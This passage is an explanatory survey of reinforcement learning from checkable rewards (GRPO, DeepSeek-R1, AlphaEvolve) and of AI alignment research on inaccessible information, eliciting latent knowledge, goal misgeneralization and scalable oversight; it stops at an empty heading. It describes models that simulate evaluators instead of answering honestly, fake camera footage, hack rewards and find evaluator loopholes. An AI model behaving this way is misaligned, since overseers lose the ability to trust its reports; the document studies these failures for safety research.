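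Step 4 needs some restraint, because a few lucky attempts could otherwise change the model too much. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of attempt $i$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The search maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta D,$$

where "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits, $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a correct attempt up to 20% likelier raises the objective, but going further earns nothing more.

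An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. The second network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes almost no computation.

The formulas do not measure the quality of the reasoning. In this basic form, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely too. Training works if, over enough questions, good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does.

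### DeepSeek-R1

According to Willison (2025), a programmer who publishes an annual review of language models, OpenAI began the trend of training on checkable answers in September 2024 with its o1 model. DeepSeek gave the main public demonstration in January 2025, when it released a comparable model and described the training.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports on two models. R1-Zero is the more revealing one, because nearly all of its training after the initial stage came from checkable answers. DeepSeek started with a network of 671 billion weights that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually train such a network next on worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek skipped this and went straight to GRPO, reasoning that human examples might limit what the model could discover. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a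 total of about 5.3 million attempts.

The evaluator used simple rules. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, it ran the submission on test cases. The model also received reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit them.

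On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model's solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches when it got stuck. The evaluator never rewarded length or self-checking directly. Training reinforced them because they led to more correct answers.

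R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same solution and was weak at writing. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added training on conversational examples and, near the end, reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics contest, barely more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. Training on checkable answers was enough to bring R1-Zero close to R1's level at contest mathematics, but it didn't make R1-Zero a good general assistant.

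DeepSeek concludes that the key ingredients were hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation wasn't needed. But the starting network had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code, which DeepSeek acknowledges allowed the network to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

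The exception in DeepSeek's results fits the theory. R1 did not improve much on its predecessor at software engineering. Those tasks could be checked, but DeepSeek explains that the evaluations took so long to run that it had done little reinforcement learning on the tasks.

These scores date from early 2025, and newer models have far surpassed them. Willison writes that by the end of that year, reasoning had become a signature feature of models from nearly every major lab. In a passage Willison quoted in December 2025, Karpathy describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the year's major new stage of training. Researchers were still using GRPO as the baseline in October 2026, when *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reported a variant that scored 6.0 points higher across five mathematics benchmarks.

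### AlphaEvolve and problems worth solving once

DeepSeek wanted a model that could answer new questions, so it had to worry about whether the training would generalise. Other problems are valuable enough that one solution is sufficient. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. If a search finds a better arrangement than any known, it doesn't matter whether the same search would do well with 12. Fitting a search to one problem would be overfitting in ordinary machine learning, but here the training problem is also the test problem, which Wei describes as "train=test".

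AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for solutions of this kind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores whatever a program produces. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far, along with their scores, and proposes changes to the code. The system runs each new program, scores it and adds it to a database from which the next round draws. This is a form of evolution in which the language model supplies the mutations, while its own weights stay the same.

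For many mathematical problems, the programs are themselves search procedures. The evaluator gives each program the best object found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on it, then scores the program by the size of the improvement. This helps because, as Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, calling a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that then tries millions of candidates cheaply. On one fairly simple problem, beating the best published bound cost a few dollars in language-model fees.

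AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method for 2 × 2 matrices, applied recursively, needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in this setting for 56 years. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because the same method can be applied to their blocks. For large $n \times n$ matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as $n^{2.792}$ instead of $n^{2.807}$.

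The asymmetry Wei describes is extreme here. A scheme with 48 multiplications amounts to writing a particular 16 × 16 × 16 array of numbers as the sum of 48 simpler arrays. Mathematicians hadn't found one in half a century, but checking one only requires adding the simpler arrays and comparing the 4,096 entries of the sum with those of the original array. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each scheme to the nearest whole or half number so that a match would be exact.

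Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres, and this time generalisation mattered. The evaluator was a simulator running on past workloads, and Novikov and colleagues tested the resulting rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used. Once in service, the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. The team preferred the rule, a formula a few lines long, to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers could read and debug it. Searching for a policy can therefore produce something people understand.

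Later work suggests these weren't isolated successes. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The approach has also worked outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

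Georgiev and colleagues also found that the details of the evaluator mattered a great deal. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching cylinders, because it rewarded arrangements that were nearly right. This is an example of Wei's fifth property. They also sometimes had to repair an evaluator after the system found a loophole in it.

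It is less clear how much human work the preparation takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Both can be true, since a first evaluator can be quick to write even if working out what it should reward is slow. Expertise also helped when Georgiev and colleagues asked the system for a certain kind of small set of points. Its first results fell well short of the best known construction. After they told it how small a set was possible, without explaining how to build one, it eventually matched that construction.

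### Sutton's argument from history

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI suggests the method's advantage over careful design will last. He describes the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, and they find it satisfying. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use far more computation overtakes their program.

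Many chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. About 20 years later, a combination of search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. Sutton also includes computer vision, where trained networks displaced hand-built features.

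Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that improve with more of it will keep improving, while methods that depend on their designers' knowledge improve only as fast as the designers can learn and write things down. Working on one approach also leaves researchers less time for the other. He concludes that they should build in only general methods for finding and representing complexity, and that two such methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit.

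Sutton's examples are strong evidence that search tends to beat design when both compete on the same score. They are weaker evidence about tasks that have no good score, because every field on his list had a fairly easy way to tell which program was better. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser's transcript can be compared with what the speaker said. The winning systems also still use human knowledge. Sutton notes that vision networks keep some built-in structure, and AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the problem wrote its instructions. Sutton could reply that he would expect such gains in the short term.

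### What the view concedes

Karpathy and Wei both predict a "jagged" pattern, with AI far ahead on tasks that people can verify and behind on others. Karpathy expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. For those, he writes, developers have to hope that abilities trained elsewhere will carry over, or fall back on weaker methods such as imitating people. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy was still making this point in 2026, complaining that models superb at code and mathematics could still give foolish answers about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

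The systems' builders accept similar limits. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, because no program can score them. DeepSeek says that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that scaling reinforcement learning on them remains an open challenge. It used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

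How uneven progress will be depends partly on how many more tasks people can make checkable, and Wei's answer keys and test cases show that they can make more tasks checkable. But a checkable task isn't necessarily worth optimising. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maximising the time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure that time exactly, so a company can train a system to increase it, but the measurement doesn't show whether viewers think their time was well spent.

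## The case against: outputs do not show what the evaluator cannot check

People sometimes want to know more than they can learn from the results they can check. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers there record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a network to predict where the planets will go next. The network predicts very well, but the astronomers also want to know why the planets move as they do, and nobody can read a law of gravity off its long list of weights.

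So the astronomers train the network to write an explanation beside each prediction. They can score the predictions against observations of the sky, but they can't score the explanations for correctness, because nobody knows the correct ones. Instead they reward explanations that are short and sound plausible, so the network learns to write those, and they can be quite wrong.

Christiano calls things like the missing law *inaccessible information*. He argues that powerful models will build up a lot of it, that training on outputs gives no reliable way to extract it, and that this could become dangerous.

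### Accessible and inaccessible information

On Christiano's definition, information can become accessible in two ways:

- *Direct checking.* People can test a claim about it, with the help of other accessible information if necessary. Anyone can check a prediction of what Alice will say by listening to her.
- *Transfer.* The simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies this. A model trained to predict what will happen over the next minute, hour or day might also be right about next month.

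Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two operations. Start with whatever people can check unaided, add everything that checking and transfer can reach from there, and repeat until nothing new comes in. The rest is inaccessible. Flint's reply lists Christiano's examples in pairs, including these:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
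| What's on my financial statement? | How much money do I really have? |
| What do I see on my computer screen? | Is my computer compromised? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Is there hard-to-observe damage in this component? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is this argument correct? |

A model may still use the information on the right, because it helps to predict what is on the left. Alice's thoughts cause her words, so a good model of her words may contain something like a model of her thoughts. But the model would need extra machinery to describe those thoughts. Some evidence suggests that language models hold information their answers don't reliably express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which models could estimate whether their own answers were likely to be correct, and others in which researchers found signs of truth and falsehood in a model's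 internal activity.

Christiano worries more about the equivalent of intuition than about scientific theories, which are usually simple. An experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but be unable to say much about why, except that such hunches have usually been right.

Christiano acknowledges that the definition is rough. Checking comes in degrees, and transfer is hard to rely on. One reader objected that the simplest model might transfer to false answers. Christiano replied that information counts as accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly. The reader answered that this wouldn't help much in practice, because people who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect have no reason to trust either.

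### Does a good predictor contain Newton's laws?

Flint presumed that the astronomers' network had in some sense discovered Newtonian mechanics, because that was "surely the most compact way" to predict the planets' positions far into the future. A commenter found this unrealistic, because people had used quite different models to predict movements in the sky since ancient times. Researchers have since run a close version of Flint's experiment.

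Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. This should have been easy for a network that used Newton's law, but the forces it predicted were poor. Vafa and colleagues also used software that searches for a formula to fit these forces. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs recovered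 the correct law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, as if it were fitting a curve like Kepler. With only two, they could read the gravitational force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which works out the next position from the current one and the one before.

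The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that computed forces, so a search for the most accurate predictor would have chosen it. Flint's astronomers might therefore be asking for a law that their network doesn't contain. Christiano's argument could still hold, because the network also uses the ellipse without showing it in its output. But good predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned the true explanation. Liu and colleagues could look for forces and ellipses only because they already knew the physics.

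### The evaluator-simulating policy

Suppose training gives each answer $y$ to a question $x$ a loss $L(x,y)$. The loss might compare the answer with a known one where one exists, penalise contradictions, and ask a panel whether other answers sound right. However elaborate the loss is, somebody has to be able to compute it, so it is accessible. A model that is good at predicting accessible things can therefore learn to predict the loss.

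Let $h(x)$ be the honest answer and $b(x)$ the answer with the lowest loss. By definition,

$$L(x,b(x)) = \min_y L(x,y) \le L(x,h(x)) \quad\text{for every } x,$$

and the inequality still holds after averaging over all the training questions. The policy $b$ is the evaluator-simulating policy, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. It replaces each question with another one: which answer will the evaluator score best? If people can check the answer, $b$ gives the true one. If they can't, it gives whatever they will find most convincing.

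An honest policy can at best tie with one that gives whatever answers the evaluator will rate highest. If the evaluator wrongly marks down the truth on 5 questions out of 100, the honest policy scores lower on those five. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives an example in which a model correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true reason is that Bob refuses it every third day and today is one of those days, but people might more readily believe that he refuses because the weather is cold.

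A real model can't predict the loss exactly. Suppose its estimate $\hat L$ is never wrong by more than $\delta$, and it picks the answer $\hat b(x)$ with the lowest estimate. Then

$$L(x,\hat b) \le \hat L(x,\hat b) + \delta \le \hat L(x,h) + \delta \le L(x,h) + 2\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is large, a weak model may do better by answering honestly. That advantage shrinks as models get better at predicting their evaluators. Christiano expects the evaluator-simulating policy to do at least as well as the honest one by the time models reach human level. He grants that consistency checks and very large sets of possible answers complicate this, since they may make the lowest-loss answer hard to find.

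The inequality compares the scores of two policies but doesn't determine which one a search will find. If the scores tie, the result depends on the search's other biases. Christiano suspected that these would favour simulating the evaluator, because a model that can already predict what people will say only has to redirect that ability. An honest policy requires a new mechanism for translating the model's internal representations into words.

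### Why this might be dangerous

Christiano thinks that if people fail to learn what a model knows, they could lose much more than some useful explanations, because they need to know how well things are really going, and much of that information is inaccessible. For example, they may be unable to tell whether someone is manipulating them. He doubts that anyone could optimise a checkable quantity that captures everything people care about. Even if people took the more modest approach of asking AI only for help in staying safe and gaining resources, and left the long-term decisions until later, they would still have to know whether a plan will put them in a good position next year or will only appear to.

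Christiano gives the example of a company run entirely by A/B tests, which show two versions of something to random groups of customers and keep the version that does better on some measure. Such a company would use up whatever its tests didn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose customers' goodwill, get into trouble with regulators and struggle to hire. Christiano fears that people who rely on accessible measures will lose to AI systems that use everything those systems know, just as this company would lose to better-run rivals. The comparison is imperfect because a company's profits would eventually reveal the damage, and it is harder to say what would reveal it for a whole society.

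Suppose plan $A$ produces huge numbers of paperclips, and plan $A^*$ is just as competitive but helps people flourish. If people can recognise $A$ but not $A^*$, the existence of $A^*$ does them little good. Christiano suggests that a good outcome requires human flourishing in particular to be accessible, whereas "danger just requires anything to be accessible", so long as it can serve as a long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence. He leaves open whether anyone would build a system with such a goal, on purpose or by accident.

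A commenter suggested measuring people's position by how well they could pursue a wide range of possible goals. This ability might be easier to estimate than their true values, though the commenter conceded that it is also inaccessible. Christiano agreed that the measure would be progress, but thought it would miss things such as safety and people's ability to deliberate well.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised Christiano's essay in the Alignment Newsletter and saw the main risk differently. Shah often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a very long time, which assumes that human reasoning stays reliable far beyond what anyone can check. AI reasoning may well be reliable in the same way, in which case AI systems could reach sound conclusions about inaccessible matters. The danger would then come mainly from systems that use this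 reasoning to pursue a goal people don't share.

In Shah's view, the model needs to have the right goal. But its goal isn't easy to check, because a system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is only to appear helpful may behave identically while people are watching.

### The diamond and the tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) restated the problem using a question with a definite answer, whether a diamond is in a room, so that nobody could blame the failure on disagreement about what it means to know Alice's thoughts.

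An AI protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. The AI tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. People judge by the footage because many of the sequences are too complicated for them to follow. Stopping a thief produces good footage, but so does tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

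If the predictor correctly forecasts the faked footage, its calculations must account for the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer truthfully in complicated ones.

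At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and outputs that.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief visibly fails | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: the thief visibly takes the diamond | "No" | "No" |
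| Later: the thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | "No" | "Yes" |

The two have identical losses if the training labels contain no mistakes. Otherwise, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a plausible situation where it would produce a dishonest reporter. For instance, the first player could propose that a person operate the vault, deliberately fool their colleagues and then label the footage truthfully. A reporter that copied the colleagues would then score worse. The second player could reply that a reporter that reasoned as well as possible with human concepts would detect every trick a person could devise, but would still miss one that relied on physics nobody knows. People could learn more science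 with AI help, but a network trained by gradient descent might learn faster.

Another hope is that learning favours honesty because honesty is simpler. The direct translator only has to locate human concepts inside the predictor, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason, so a penalty on complexity might select the translator. The reply is that a model of human reasoning has a fixed size, whereas translation could keep getting longer as predictors grow and their concepts move further from ours, so that simulating people would eventually become the simpler option.

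Christiano's earlier argument started from the opposite view, that simulating the evaluator looked simpler. The difference seems to be whether the model can already predict people. If it can, it already has much of what a human simulator needs. This seems true of language models, which learn from human writing, but it doesn't settle how hard honest translation would be for them.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computing time. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while the human simulator has to compute what a person would infer. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make the direct translator faster. They also suggested comparing answers across similar cases. If a reporter mentions tampering when the fake screen later rips, but not in a nearly identical case where it stays intact, it is probably reporting what people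 would notice.

None of these methods met the game's standard for a guarantee, but that standard is very high. One plausible failure is enough to reject a method, and the game doesn't estimate how often that failure would happen. The three thought many promising approaches remained unexplored and expected significant progress within a year. Researchers were still proposing methods in 2026. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalizing correctly to an evaluator it was never trained under.

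### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves part of the argument as a theorem. It represents the model's situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some variables describe the world, one is the model's decision, and one is its score. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the model can see that variable when it decides.

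Their main example is an AI that reports the weather. It sees three measurements, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, for temperature, rainfall and wind speed. It receives a question $Q$, gives an answer $D$ and gets a score $U$. Sunshine, $Y$, affects the measurements, so arrows run from $Y$ to each of them. No arrow runs from $Y$ to $D$, because no instrument records sunshine, or from $Y$ to $U$, because the developers can't base a score on something they don't observe.

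The theorem depends on three definitions.

- A *distribution* $\sigma$ fixes how the variables behave, and changing it represents a new setting. Temperatures might average 10°C in training and 20°C in reports from a hotter country. $\mathcal S$ is the set of distributions available in training.
- An *agent* is a rule that supplies a policy for each distribution. It is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected score under every one of them. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero, the agent learns of this, and the developers score its answers against another station. A robustly capable agent will stop reporting "no wind" and infer the wind from other evidence.
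- An answer $y$ is *honest* if, according to the agent's own model of the world $\mathcal M^A$, no other value is more probable given what the agent observes. If $o$ stands for those observations,

$$\Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y \mid o) \quad\text{for every possible } \hat y.$$

An honest answer can be false. For example, a referee may honestly make a bad call because he wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful policies coincide for agents that are capable enough and whose observations settle the answer. Their proof uses an earlier result that an agent close to optimal under every shift must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. The orbit-predicting network isn't a counterexample, because its builders trained it to do well at one task and didn't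 show that it was near-optimal under every shift.

Although this makes rewarding true answers look like a good way to train honesty, the reward comes from an evaluator. Let $E$ be the evaluator's best guess about $Y$, and let the agent score 1 if $D=E$ and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because getting the highest score requires repeating those mistakes.

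The main theorem covers an evaluator that is perfect throughout training. Suppose that:

1. the evaluator makes no mistakes under any distribution in $\mathcal S$;
2. it makes mistakes under at least one distribution $\tilde\sigma$ outside $\mathcal S$;
3. the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $\mathcal S$.

Then training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

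To prove it, compare two ways of scoring an answer:

$$U_{\text{true}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{eval}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y^*$ is the value of $Y$ that is really most probable given what the agent observes. Under every distribution in $\mathcal S$, the evaluator's most probable verdict is also $y^*$, so the two rules have the same optimal policies. Now take an agent that is optimal for $U_{\text{eval}}$ under all distributions, including those outside $\mathcal S$. In training it is also optimal for $U_{\text{true}}$, so its scores match those of an honest agent that is equally capable. The training strategy is indifferent between them and may therefore return this one. Under $\tilde\sigma$ the evaluator's most probable verdict on some question is a different value,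 $y_E$, and the agent answers $y_E$.

Suppose an engineer labels 10,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A policy that detects faults and a policy that predicts the engineer's verdict both score 10,000. Adding another 10,000 pieces that the engineer also labels correctly would not distinguish them, because they differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

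The argument depends heavily on the word "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent. The conclusion follows easily from that assumption. It is harder to establish whether the assumption describes real training, since gradient descent can favour some policies over others even when their scores are equal. The theorem also rules out certainty without giving any probabilities. Its conclusion would hold equally for a training method that produced a dishonest agent once in a billion runs and for one that did so in half of them.

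The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Developers who could inspect the agent's internal workings might have grounds to prefer one agent to another. The theorem understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. An agent whose concepts were very different from people's might have no honest answer that they could understand.

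### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already shown in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that different policies can earn the same training score. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so a policy that fetched the coin and one that ran to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

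The experimenters then put the coin elsewhere. The trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the hazards, so its skills had carried over to the new levels even though it was pursuing the wrong goal. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, to distinguish it from failures where the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than this would predict, so training may have given it a weak tendency to seek the coin.

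*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar result for language models. In a biased training set, the correct answer was always in position A. Every label was right, but the trained policy chose answers by their position. Its behaviour also changed on data it had never trained on.

CoinRun's problem was easy to fix. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to fetch it from anywhere. In *CoinRun*, another agent learned to go for the coin after further training on the new levels, without any reward information from them. So the training data doesn't have to include every case in which two policies differ, and a modest number may be enough for the agent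 to learn the intended one.

The experimenters could do this because they knew where the coin was. With the diamond, the equivalent would be to train on cases where the footage misleads the people watching but the trainers know the truth. The trainers can stage such thefts only with tricks that people understand, so they would have to hope that honesty about those thefts carries over to thefts that use tricks nobody has thought of.

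## The case for giving evaluators AI assistance

The people guarding the diamond judge the footage without help, so a clever enough trick will fool them. But an AI that can invent such tricks might also be able to help people spot them. Some researchers therefore think people can keep using evaluation and search if they strengthen the evaluators along with the policies. They call the problem of how to do this *scalable oversight*.

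The case for AI assistance depends on the help making judging easier, and on the helpers being easier to train than the systems they help judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. They note that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, but that asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging easier than answering. They add that each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps people judge.

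### Three ways to judge a long report

Suppose an AI writes a 100-page engineering report recommending a design for a footbridge, and a reviewer has an hour to score it. A table on page 61 assumes a stronger steel than the one listed on page 14, so the bridge could collapse. The reviewer would understand this flaw immediately if someone pointed it out, but probably won't find it alone.

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues propose, trains a series of agents that each help people to judge the next:

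1. People train an agent, $A_1$, on narrow jobs they can score unaided, such as checking whether two pages list the same materials. This is ordinary training on human ratings, with a reward model.
2. $A_1$ helps them to score $A_2$, whose job is to review whole chapters.
3. $A_2$ helps them to score $A_3$, which writes the reports. When $A_2$ flags the mismatched steel, the reviewer gives the report a low score, and training makes similar mistakes less likely.

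The reviewer has to divide up the work so that the helpers cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the steel, getting it wrong won't lower a policy's score. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a division of the work and another to point out what it omits.

*Iterated amplification* starts from the reviewer's own reasoning. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop that would work like this for the bridge:

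1. The reviewer splits "Is this design safe?" into smaller questions, such as how much weight the main beam must carry and how strong its steel is.
2. Copies of the current model answer these questions, looking only at the pages they need.
3. The reviewer combines their answers into an overall verdict.
4. Training teaches the model to give that verdict directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The improved model becomes the helper in the next round.

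At first the model's answers are useless and the reviewer does all the work. Suppose the reviewer always asks the model five smaller questions and the model learns to imitate the results perfectly. After one round it matches one person working alone. After two it matches a team of six, after three a team of 31, and after four a team of 156. The standard for a good answer comes from how the reviewer splits questions and combines the results, so nobody has to supply the correct verdict.

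Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding the shortest route through a network. A model trained this way learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split real ones.

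In *debate*, an opponent has a reason to look for the flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

1. Two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, each answer the question. Alice answers that the bridge is safe, and Bob that it isn't.
2. They take turns making short statements. Bob objects that the main beam is too weak, Alice cites the strength given on page 61, and Bob replies that page 14 lists a weaker steel.
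3. The reviewer compares the two pages and declares Bob the winner.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of statements that win likelier.

The reviewer reads two pages instead of a hundred. In debate, Bob gains by bringing up the steel, whereas in amplification the reviewer would have had to think to ask about it. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say people will have to test whether that holds for each kind of question.

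### How much a limited judge could learn from a debate

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could help a judge. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length. If one AI proposes a solution and $H$ checks it, the pair can solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

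Now let Alice and Bob take turns. Given a question $q$, Alice makes a statement $x_0$, Bob replies with $x_1$, and so on, until $H$ reads the whole exchange and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\;\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening move, and an answer to every reply Bob could make at each later turn, that together guarantee she wins. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a number of moves that grows polynomially. So for any such problem there is a fast judge for whom Alice wins under optimal play exactly when the answer is yes.

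For example, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many primes there are below $2^{64}$. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 64 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge just has to check the additions and test that number, instead of testing all of the roughly 18 quintillion numbers in the range.

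"Optimal play" assumes that both debaters always find their best move, however much computing that takes. Here Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, and finding out could be as hard as counting the primes himself. The theorem also assumes a judge who applies $H$ without mistakes. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and acknowledge that no practical system can play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close to optimal play will still be honest, even if they sometimes miss an argument.

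### What happens when people and models judge debates

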